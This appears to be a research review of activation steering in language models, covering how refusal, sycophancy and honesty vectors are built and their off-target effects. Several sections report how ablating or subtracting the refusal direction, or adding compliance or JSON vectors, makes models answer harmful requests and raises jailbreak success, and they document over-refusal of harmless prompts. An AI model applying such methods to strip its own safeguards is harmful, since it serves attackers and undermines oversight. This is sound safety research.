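# Off-target effects of safety steering vectors across model families

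## Steering vectors, target behaviors and off-target effects

A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a language model's behavior when someone adds it to the model's internal state, or removes it, while the model runs. Steering requires no retraining or change to the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or fewer requests, agree less readily with users, or invent fewer facts. The behavior the vector is meant to change is the target behavior, and any other change it causes is an off-target effect. Off-target effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored three open models on a fixed list of 67 behaviors and found that steering one behavior shifted an average of about 22 to 33 others. A vector that improves one safety behavior may therefore weaken another that nobody was measuring.

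### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the architecture behind the models discussed here, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that stands for that token alone. Each layer then reads the stream and adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 numbers at each position and passes through 32 layers.

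An activation is the state of the residual stream at one layer and one position. Both the appeal of steering and most of its problems arise because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it. Anything an experimenter inserts at layer 13 therefore carries over to layer 14 and beyond, where later computations may use it, transform it or leave it alone.

### Building a vector from contrasting examples

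Steering relies on the working assumption that a behavior corresponds to a direction in activation space, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers find the direction by comparing activations from examples that show the behavior with activations from examples that do not.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) does this with multiple-choice questions. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took questions with two answers, A and B, of which one shows the behavior. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each letter appended, and recorded the residual stream at the letter. The vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

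v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behavior, and h⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer. The two texts differ by a single letter, so the question's topic and wording largely cancel. Their refusal vector came from 408 such questions and their sycophancy vector from 1,000.

Steering vectors can also be computed without paired examples. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones, a method called difference in means. The arithmetic matches CAA's, because the mean of paired differences equals the difference of the two means, but the two methods contrast different things. A CAA refusal vector separates two answers to the same question, while theirs separates two kinds of request and could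 therefore pick up the harmfulness of the request along with the refusal that usually follows. To address this, they computed a candidate vector for every layer and every token position between the instruction and the reply, then kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in validation prompts while changing little else.

### Addition and ablation

The simplest way to apply a vector is to add it:

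x′ = x + αv

The coefficient α is the steering strength. A positive value promotes the behavior and a negative value suppresses it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a weakness of the formula, which doesn't account for how much of the behavior is already present. For example, it applies the same steering whether the model was about to refuse a prompt or answer it.

Directional ablation removes a direction instead. Let r be the direction scaled to length 1. The dot product r · x measures how far the activation extends along r, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

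x′ = x − (r · x) r

Ablation sets the component along r to zero. There is no strength to choose, and the size of the change equals the size of the original component. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and token position, which stops the model from representing the direction anywhere in the residual stream, but they added vectors at only one layer. A study that compares the side effects of addition and ablation is therefore often also comparing an intervention at one layer with an intervention at every layer.

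Addition leaves three settings open.

The best depth for steering differs between models. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the strongest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, selected layers 11 to 16 in two Llama models and one Mistral model, all with 32 layers, but layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28.

*Token position.* CAA adds its vector at every position after the user's prompt. Arditi and colleagues added theirs at every position, including those in the prompt. Others steer at one chosen position, hoping to disturb the model's other behavior less.

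The strength of a steering vector is hard to judge from its raw coefficient alone. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses nonzero coefficients from 500 to 5,000 in either direction for a Gemma model and from 50 to 500 for a Qwen model, because Qwen's activations are shorter at the steered layer. Raj instead divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the residual stream at the same layer. A value of 0.2 then means that the added vector is one fifth as long as a typical activation, in any model.

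### How refusal, sycophancy and honesty become datasets

A vector captures whatever separates its two sets of examples, so the dataset is in practice the definition of the behavior.

The examples used for refusal are fairly uniform. One CAA question, for instance, asks how to plagiarize an essay without detection, and is paired with one answer that offers a trick and another that declines. Scoring takes more care, because a reply can lack a stock refusal phrase and still be useless to an attacker. Arditi and colleagues therefore searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and separately used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the reply was harmful. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering across nine areas of safety, reports the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Measuring over-refusal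 requires separate prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

Sycophancy datasets differ more from one another. In many CAA items, a user describes their background, for example as a committed Sikh, and then asks which of two opinions the model prefers. The sycophantic answer is the one such a user would like, and neither answer is factually correct or incorrect. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses checkable claims. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model counts as sycophantic if it repeats the 5. The paper keeps only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors from ignorance aren't counted as sycophancy.

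Honesty is the least settled of the three. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) observes that the literature often equates it with truthfulness and with freedom from hallucination, and that no agreed definition exists. The three compare different things:

- Honesty compares what a model states with what it holds to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests this by drawing out a statement with one prompt and a belief with another, and counts a lie when they differ.
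- Truthfulness compares what a model states with the facts. TruthfulQA, a widely used test, offers a true statement and a popular misconception.
- Freedom from hallucination compares what a model states with its sources. Siu and colleagues separate contradictions of the text in the prompt (intrinsic hallucination) from claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports (extrinsic hallucination).

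A statement can be honest but untruthful, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives honest mistakes as its example. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, and adds that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. In measurements from *The MASK Benchmark*, models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

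Steering a model to hallucinate less can even make its answers less truthful. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steer models to follow the passage they are given, using a dataset of altered passages. For example, the Arkansas Razorbacks won the American college basketball championship in 1994, but an altered passage names Duke as the winner, and the steered model should answer "Duke". That answer passes the hallucination test but is false. If the same vector were labeled "honesty", a reader would expect the model to answer "Arkansas". In the CAA hallucination set, by contrast, a model scores well by rejecting a false premise in the question, such as the idea that a magical map from *Harry Potter* helped to bring the United States into the First World War.

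### Off-target effects and collapse

To measure an effect, researchers score the steered and unsteered models on the same test and take the difference. This difference is the target effect if the test measures the target behavior, and an off-target effect if it measures anything else. Ong and colleagues call these the self-effect and the cross-effect. By definition, the vector must cause the effect, but any large disturbance may change a model somewhat. Control directions, such as random vectors of the same length, help show whether an effect is specific to the vector being tested.

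An off-target effect need not be harmful. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which tracks eleven side-effect measures, found that weak steering sometimes raised off-target scores above those of the unsteered model. Two behaviors are entangled when steering one systematically changes the other. Siu and colleagues measure entanglement as the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target area. Squaring discards the sign, so a gain of ten points counts the same as a loss of ten. A high entanglement score therefore indicates that a vector is imprecise, but readers need the separate results to tell whether it is dangerous.

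Collapse is a separate effect in which strong enough steering makes the model write repetitive or broken text, so behavior scores no longer measure its behavior. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers passed a coherence check at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. The number of answers that are both coherent and harmful is low at strength 1 because the model still behaves well, and low at strength 5 because few answers are coherent. Without the coherence pass rates, the low number at strength 5 could be mistaken for safety.

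Multiple-choice tests can hide a model's degradation, since a broken model still has to favor A or B. *Playing Devil's Advocate* treats a choice rate near one half as one sign of degradation. Raj selected steering settings on multiple-choice tests, then had the steered models write freely. He discarded 12 of 288 matched sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended.

Researchers therefore set a limit in advance. Ong and colleagues accept a strength only if perplexity, a measure of how surprising the unsteered model finds the text, rises by at most 20 percent and the text does not repeat itself too much. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tracks the share of valid answers, which stayed above 88 percent up to strength 2 and dropped below 68 percent at strength 4. These thresholds are conventions. A slight loss of fluency is an off-target effect like any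 other, and it becomes collapse when the remaining scores can no longer be trusted.

### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only its target. Goyal and Daumé divide it into three types, according to what should stay the same. Their main case is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request, such as explaining how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and the steering vector is meant to make it answer.

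General specificity means that steering preserves abilities unrelated to the target behavior. For example, a steered model should solve the school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark as well as it did before steering.

Control specificity concerns a closely related behavior that the intervention should preserve, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb.

Robust specificity means that the model keeps that related behavior when conditions change. For example, it should still refuse the bomb request when the request comes after a jailbreak, a passage written to get around the model's safeguards.

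Most earlier evaluations that Goyal and Daumé reviewed tested general specificity at most, but a steering method can preserve one kind of specificity and lose another. In their over-refusal experiments, most methods left general abilities and ordinary refusals largely intact, yet resistance to jailbreaks fell in all four models they tested.

### Where the target ends

Suppose the vector against over-refusal also makes the model answer the bomb request. For Goyal and Daumé this is an off-target effect, because their target is compliance with harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, and they want to preserve its refusal of harmful ones. Siu and colleagues suppress refusal on purpose, to measure how easily a model can be made to comply with harmful requests, so for them an identical answer would be the target effect.

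The definition still holds, but a target has to specify the prompts as well as the response, because "less refusal" is ambiguous without saying which requests the model should stop refusing. The target also has to be fixed before the measurement, or a researcher could widen it afterwards to include any awkward result. Even then, some requests are hard to classify. In one test prompt used by Ong and colleagues, a user who claims permission to test a client's security asks how attackers try out stolen passwords. An answer could count as a reduction in over-refusal or a loss of safety, depending on who labels the prompt.

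The question is harder for sycophancy. Buchan built a vector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing replies, then tested it with users on both sides of each topic, such as one who says the Earth is flat and one who says it is round. At strength 2, the vector reduced agreement on matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, by 92 percent for one side and 75 percent for the other, as intended. But it also reduced agreement with well-established facts by 20 percent. A test with only the false statements would have missed this because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

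The lost agreement with true claims is an off-target effect, even though building the vector from agreement and disagreement explains it. A vector against sycophancy is meant to stop deference to the user, and saying that the Earth is round defers to nobody. The loss also seems avoidable. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones when they built their vectors, and steering one behavior left the other nearly unchanged. The comparison is loose, because they mostly increased sycophancy while Buchan reduced it, and their main tests used arithmetic and simple facts.

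Besides still agreeing with true statements, a model steered against sycophancy should keep its answer when the user merely insists and change it when the user brings evidence. A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test of resistance to pressure alone. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests both behaviors, and plain steering met its standard of selectivity in only 5 of 36 settings.

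### Two directions and one push

A small calculation shows how an off-target effect might arise. Let a be the direction of the steering vector and b the direction for some other behavior, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of −0.3. For vectors of length 1 the cosine equals the dot product, so adding 4 units along a gives

b · (x + 4a) = b · x + 4(a · b) = b · x − 1.2

The activation has moved by −1.2 along b, although b was not the target. A component of 2.0 along b would fall to 0.8. Ablation has a similar side effect, but its size depends on the activation's component along a. Removing a component of 5 along a moves the activation by +1.5 along b, while removing a component of −5 moves it by −1.5. Some overlap between directions is to be expected if models pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

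Now let b be the refusal direction. The calculation describes one activation at one layer, so it doesn't show that the model will refuse less. That depends partly on scale. If harmful and harmless prompts lie 30 units apart along b, a shift of 1.2 is probably lost in ordinary variation, but if they lie 2 units apart, it could change many decisions. It also depends on whether the later layers use b to produce a refusal, which is unknown, since a direction can separate two sets of examples very well without influencing what the model does.

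The cosine between two vectors is also the same in both directions, but the effects of steering often differ. Adding 4 units along b would move the activation by −1.2 along a, the same as in the reverse case, so this negative cosine can only predict that steering toward either behavior suppresses the other. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No single cosine can predict both results. The cosine does carry some information, since Raj measured a rank correlation of 0.29 across four models between the cosine of two behavior vectors and the effect of steering one on the other. Off-target effects are still possible when the cosine is zero, because later layers can turn a push along a into movement along b.

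## What changes when refusal is steered

Much of the research on steering refusal builds on a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found that in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction controls whether the model refuses. When they ablated this direction, the models answered harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, for example, stock refusal phrases appeared in 95 percent of responses to harmful requests before ablation and 1 percent after. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too.

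Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals for lack of ability. It finds that these directions differ, but that steering along them produces a shared trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, summarizes two other results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for refusal from a direction for the harmfulness of the request, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Arditi and colleagues leave open what their direction means, and say that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

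### What removing refusal costs

Arditi and colleagues ran the ablated models on six benchmarks. Five of them cover general knowledge (MMLU), school math (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and common sense (Winogrande and a shortened HellaSwag). Scores on these five fell by less than 1 percent on average, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on Winogrande.

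On the sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, all 13 models scored lower, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Within each of the five model families, the larger models lost less. For instance, Qwen 1.8B lost 4.6 points and Qwen 72B lost 1.4.

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions close to those that models refuse, on topics such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unsteered Llama 3 8B rejects the premise, while the ablated model answers that there is no definitive proof but suggests reasons why governments might hide the truth. Rejecting a conspiracy theory resembles refusing a request, so it makes some sense that ablation weakens both. But the question is harmless, so if the target is refusal of harmful requests, the worse answer is an off-target effect. This effect may have little to do with steering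 itself, since Yang and colleagues (2023) saw TruthfulQA scores fall in the same way after they removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

The losses on the other benchmarks are small partly because of how the direction was selected. Arditi and colleagues discarded every candidate whose ablation caused a large change in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts, as measured by KL divergence. Their results therefore show that each model has a refusal direction with few side effects. An unfiltered direction could cause larger losses.

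Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal vector suppressed refusal about as well as ablating its direction, but raised the model's loss more, meaning that the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. On replies that Llama 3 8B had written itself, the loss was 0.195 without steering, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. Subtraction also raised the loss more than ablation did in the other 12 models, both on their own replies and on web text. This is probably because activations on a harmless prompt have only a small component along the refusal direction for ablation to remove, while subtraction takes away the full vector and pushes the activations into a region they rarely occupy.

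Of the six benchmarks, only TruthfulQA measures anything close to another safety behavior. Siu and colleagues later looked for effects on other safety behaviors, including changes in sycophancy and moral judgment after refusal ablation.

### Why adding refusal makes a model refuse everything

With the refusal direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This happens because the vector's length is the average distance between harmful and harmless prompts, so adding it moves a typical harmless prompt to about where the harmful ones lie. Harmful prompts move just as far, but the model was already refusing most of them. Adding a shorter vector doesn't solve the problem, because the harmless prompts closest to refusal, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, will be the first to be refused.

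The selection procedure also favors blanket refusal. Arditi and colleagues kept a direction only if adding it made the model refuse harmless validation prompts, which they took as proof that the direction was sufficient for refusal. A model that refuses everything is useless, which is probably why most later studies test only the removal of refusal.

An exception is the work of O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, who tried to strengthen refusal as a defense. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Theirs had 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time. They noted which features were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused one plainly harmful request, tested those features one by one, and then held the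 most effective one at a high value. If d is the feature's direction and z its current value, holding it at c changes the activation to

x′ = x + (c − z) d

For most harmless text, z should be close to 0, so the formula reduces to ordinary addition with steering strength c. The results also resemble those of addition. The table gives percentages for Phi-3 Mini at two values of c. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, some of them disguised.

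| | Unsteered | c = 10 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

At the higher value, the model's refusal rate was 38 percentage points higher on harmful requests and 62 points higher on harmless ones. In multi-turn conversations designed to lead the model into harmful answers, the attack success rate fell from 56 to 33 percent.

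The benchmark losses are harder to explain than the extra refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't account for the lower scores. The model gave wrong answers in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and chose option C far more often than any other. The autoencoder itself didn't cause the losses either, since Phi-3 Mini scored 66.5 on MMLU and 85.7 on GSM8K when they passed activations through it without steering.

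To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature did, and it led the model to claim, for example, that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses come from the limits of feature steering in general, not from a special conflict between safety and ability. One comparison feature is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it is some evidence that the losses aren't specific to refusal. Amplifying the philosophy feature also changed how often the model refused. In a sample of 250 prompts, refusals of harmful requests fell from about 58 to 34 percent, and refusals of harmless ones rose from about 6 to 30 percent. Some of the apparent refusals of harmless requests may be rambling answers that the classifier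 mislabeled.

How much the model loses depends heavily on the strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, a light setting of c = 1 raised refusal of harmful requests from 59.8 to 67.5 percent, and the GSM8K score went up from 78.9 to 83.9. At c = 2.5, refusal reached 80.0 percent, but GSM8K had dropped to 60.7 and MMLU from 68.0 to 59.1. At c = 3, refusal was only 2 points higher again, and GSM8K stood at 7.1. Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, was 8 percent both without steering and at c = 2.5. (The paper's main table prints 60.65 percent for the steered model, which is its GSM8K score and looks like a copying error. The appendix gives 8.00.)

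Most of the side effects came from steering on harmless prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini at c = 12 only if a separate classifier had flagged the prompt as unsafe, the model still refused 85.9 percent of harmful requests. It refused 9.1 percent of harmless ones, and scored 66.2 on MMLU and 84.7 on GSM8K. A written instruction to be responsible cut the success rate of the multi-turn attacks to 29 percent, slightly below the steered model's 33, and hardly changed the benchmark scores. But it raised over-refusal on XSTest from 21.6 to 55.2 percent, more than steering did.

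These figures may not apply to ordinary steering vectors. Goyal and Daumé excluded sparse autoencoders from their comparison because earlier studies had found them less effective than vectors and sometimes damaging to a model's abilities.

### Removing only the mistaken refusals

Goyal and Daumé's experiment on over-refusal had a gentler aim than removing refusal altogether. They tested five methods on four instruction-tuned models. Four of the methods add a vector:

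- difference in means;
- a linear probe, which uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two sets of examples apart;
- a supervised steering vector, trained directly to make the desired replies more likely;
- ReFT-r1, which combines the training goals of the probe and the supervised vector.

The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones. It removes some of the first direction's overlap with the second, then ablates what is left of the first.

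In the main experiment, the examples of desired behavior included refusals of harmful requests so that each method could learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé then chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless prompts from compliance with harmful ones. On suspicious-sounding but harmless prompts from the same source as the training data, all five methods increased the share that each of the four models answered, by 0.04 to 0.32. On a harder set from another source, the changes ranged from −0.21 to +0.57, and the supervised vector did worst in three of the four models.

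The next table shows what else changed. Each cell gives the unsteered score, from 0 to 1, followed by the range of absolute changes across the five methods. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score that Llama Guard 2 assigns to the replies.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 (−0.08 to +0.03) | 0.45 (+0.02 to +0.06) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
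| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 (−0.29 to −0.01) | 0.19 (−0.17 to −0.01) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.49 (−0.08 to +0.02) | 0.31 (+0.01 to +0.07) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.00) | 0.00 (no change) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

The supervised vector caused the two large benchmark losses, both in Qwen. The other four methods lowered Qwen's scores by at most 0.03 on MMLU and 0.04 on GSM8K. Gemma's GSM8K scores can't show whether steering hurt performance, because the unsteered model already scored zero. Gemma often gave the right answer but ignored the required format, and under more lenient grading the steered and unsteered versions did about equally well.

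Steering mostly did not reduce refusal of plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé report significant drops in 4 of the 20 combinations of model and method, one in Llama 3.1 8B and three in Llama 3.2 3B. Safety fell in all 20 when they put jailbreaks in front of the same kind of request, testing 25 jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful requests.

The paper's text describes these drops in relative terms, which are easy to mistake for the absolute changes in the table. In Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe lowered safety from 0.55 to 0.25. That is a loss of 30 percentage points, but the paper reports it as a 55 percent drop because 0.30 is 55 percent of 0.55. The relative ranges are 35 to 55 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 to 30 percent for Qwen, 8 to 16 percent for Llama 3.2 3B and 17 to 27 percent for Gemma. Qwen's range leaves out the supervised vector, whose loss of 0.05 is about 8 percent. Relative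 figures also make Gemma look much more fragile than Llama 3.2 3B, because Gemma started with a lower safety score. Their largest absolute losses were nearly equal, at 0.16 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Goyal and Daumé repeated the experiment without refusals of harmful requests in the training examples and found similar gains and losses overall. The supervised vector was an exception. With the refusals included, it lost less safety under jailbreaks (0.05 instead of 0.22 in Qwen, for example), but in three of the models its benefit on the harder over-refusal prompts disappeared or turned negative. It seems to have avoided some of the safety loss because it was less effective at reducing over-refusal.

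To look for the cause, Goyal and Daumé projected the models' activations onto the two directions along which they vary most. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that pushes suspicious-looking harmless requests toward compliance would then push jailbroken harmful requests toward it too. Two dimensions out of several thousand can't establish that this is the whole cause, but the account does explain why the models still refuse most plain harmful requests, which start further from the harmless ones.

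### Vectors meant for something else

Refusal can also weaken when a developer steers a model for a purpose unrelated to harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors from harmless data and tested them on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply, then extracted the direction that separates the two kinds of opening. The JSON vector was the average difference between prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

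Both vectors had their intended effects. The compliance vector reduced the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 18 to 1 percent in Gemma, from 9 to 6 percent in Llama 2 and from 2 to 0 percent in Llama 3. The JSON vector raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The compliance and JSON vectors also raised the attack success rate in every model, even on undisguised harmful requests. With the compliance vector, the share of 400 such requests that Llama 3 answered rose from 2 to 38.5 percent. A developer using that vector would have gotten answers to two more of 100 harmless prompts, but also to about 146 more of the 400 harmful ones. With the JSON vector, Llama 2's rate rose from 0 to 11.5 percent.

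Both vectors also made jailbreak tools more effective. One automated tool succeeded on 77 percent of requests against the unsteered Llama 2, 95 percent with the compliance vector and 89 percent with the JSON vector. The success rates of two other tools rose by 10 and 14 points with the compliance vector and by 4 and 6 points with the JSON vector. However, Xiong and colleagues tested those two on only 50 requests, so a gain of 4 points means two more successes.

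The JSON vector is stronger evidence for an off-target effect than the compliance vector, because JSON output has nothing to do with refusal. The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, and nothing in its construction limits it to harmless requests. It repeats, from harmless data, much of what Arditi and colleagues had done on purpose. The JSON vector's effect might still come from an overlap with the refusal direction, or from the disturbance that any added vector causes. Korznikov and colleagues (2025), whom Xiong and colleagues cite, found that even random directions can weaken a model's safeguards.

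Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few words of the reply. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a reply y to a request x can be split after the first k tokens:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

According to Qi and colleagues (2024), safety training mostly affects the first factor. A model learns to begin its reply to a harmful request with something like "Sorry, I can't", and the rest follows from that beginning. If a steering vector makes another beginning more likely, the second factor offers little protection, because a model that has started to answer tends to continue. This would explain how formatting can affect refusal, since a reply in JSON starts with a bracket instead of an apology.

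To test the account, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful replies written by another model and compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token. The KL divergence between them was largest at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly fell to a low level. Both models were given the same text, so the low later values mean that the unsteered model, once given a compliant beginning, predicted the rest much as the steered model did, as the account requires. A more direct test would be to force the steered model to begin with an apology and check whether it refused again.

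The second piece of evidence is a two-dimensional map of prompt activations at a late layer. The compliance vector moved 60.8 percent of harmful prompts to the harmless side of the map, and the JSON vector moved 58.2 percent. The map was made with t-SNE, which preserves which points are neighbors but distorts larger distances, so these percentages are at best a rough guide. They are also nearly equal, although the compliance vector weakened refusal considerably more than the JSON vector did.

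## What changes when honesty or sycophancy is steered

To judge honesty or sycophancy, researchers have to compare the reply with something outside it, such as the facts, a supplied passage or the user's opinion, whereas they can usually recognize a refusal from the reply alone. For example, "yes, that's right" may be an honest answer to one user and flattery to another. A steering vector can improve a model's results on one of these comparisons and worsen them on another.

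### Truthfulness and "no comment"

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to steer language models, mainly LLaMA 7B, toward the truth. Using the model's activations, a simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones with accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. The activations therefore seemed to carry information that was not reflected in its answers.

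Li and colleagues steered attention heads, the parallel parts of each layer's attention step, before their outputs reach the residual stream. They trained a classifier on every head, kept the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and added to each of those heads' outputs the vector

α σ θ

Here θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it. The strength α is therefore measured in standard deviations, and it is set to 15.

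They tested the result on TruthfulQA. Because that benchmark accepts "I have no comment" as a true answer, its main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Dividing the main score by the share of true answers gives the informative share. The table shows percentages before and after steering for LLaMA 7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups fine-tuned from LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text.

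| Model | True | True × informative | Informative | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 97 → 89 | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 99 → 98 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 93 → 84 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

All three models became more truthful and worse at predicting ordinary text. LLaMA and Vicuna also gave fewer informative answers, while Alpaca hardly changed. When Li and colleagues raised the steering strength further in LLaMA, "I have no comment" became more frequent and the combined score eventually fell. This off-target loss of helpfulness would look like progress if only truthfulness were measured, because a model that always declined to comment would score 100 percent.

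Selecting whole heads seems to have limited the damage. When Li and colleagues instead steered an equal number of individual coordinates, chosen from across all the heads, LLaMA's true answers rose to 55.3 percent, more than with whole heads. But the combined score was lower, at 39.2 percent, and the loss on web text reached 4.01.

At strength α = 20, steering along a random direction raised the loss from 2.16 to 2.19, while steering along the truthful direction raised it to 2.41. The larger increase may therefore be specific to the truthful direction. But the method scales each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so the same α can shift the activations by different amounts in different directions.

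Steering LLaMA with the directions and settings from TruthfulQA raised its multiple-choice accuracy on three knowledge tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on trivia questions, and from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU. Li and colleagues say the MMLU gain is probably due in part to its questions resembling TruthfulQA's.

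*Representation Engineering* (2023) looked for directions behind a wide range of safety-relevant behaviors and reported the best TruthfulQA results of its time. Reviewing earlier evaluations, Goyal and Daumé credit it with testing general abilities and partly testing a neighboring behavior, because it checked whether strengthening refusal of harmful requests also increased refusal of harmless ones. They found no test of robust specificity in either of these early projects.

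### Following the wrong passage

Goyal and Daumé's own hallucination experiment included such a test. They took the four models from their over-refusal experiment and steered them to follow a supplied passage even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. Each training example paired a question and an altered passage with either the passage's answer or the original answer. They also added questions without a passage, paired with the original answer, to preserve the models' own knowledge.

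They then tested three situations. In the basketball example, the steered model should name Duke as the 1994 champion when it is given the altered passage that names Duke. It should name Arkansas when it has no passage, or when the passage is on a related topic but doesn't answer the question, such as one that names Kentucky as the 1996 champion.

Each cell in the next table gives the unsteered score, from 0 to 1, followed by the range of changes across the five steering methods.

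| Model | Altered passage: gives the passage's answer | No passage: gives the original answer | Irrelevant passage: gives the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 (+0.17 to +0.22) | 0.49 (−0.06 to +0.03) | 0.46 (−0.25 to −0.21) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 (+0.21 to +0.27) | 0.42 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.25 (−0.24 to −0.17) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 (+0.08 to +0.15) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.00) | 0.22 (−0.18 to −0.14) |
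| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 (+0.08 to +0.14) | 0.18 (−0.04 to +0.02) | 0.14 (−0.13 to −0.10) |

Every method made every model follow the altered passage more often and perform worse when given an irrelevant one. The losses look smaller in the weaker models only because those models started with lower scores. Gemma's score fell from 0.14 to between 0.01 and 0.04, and Qwen's from 0.25 to between 0.01 and 0.08.

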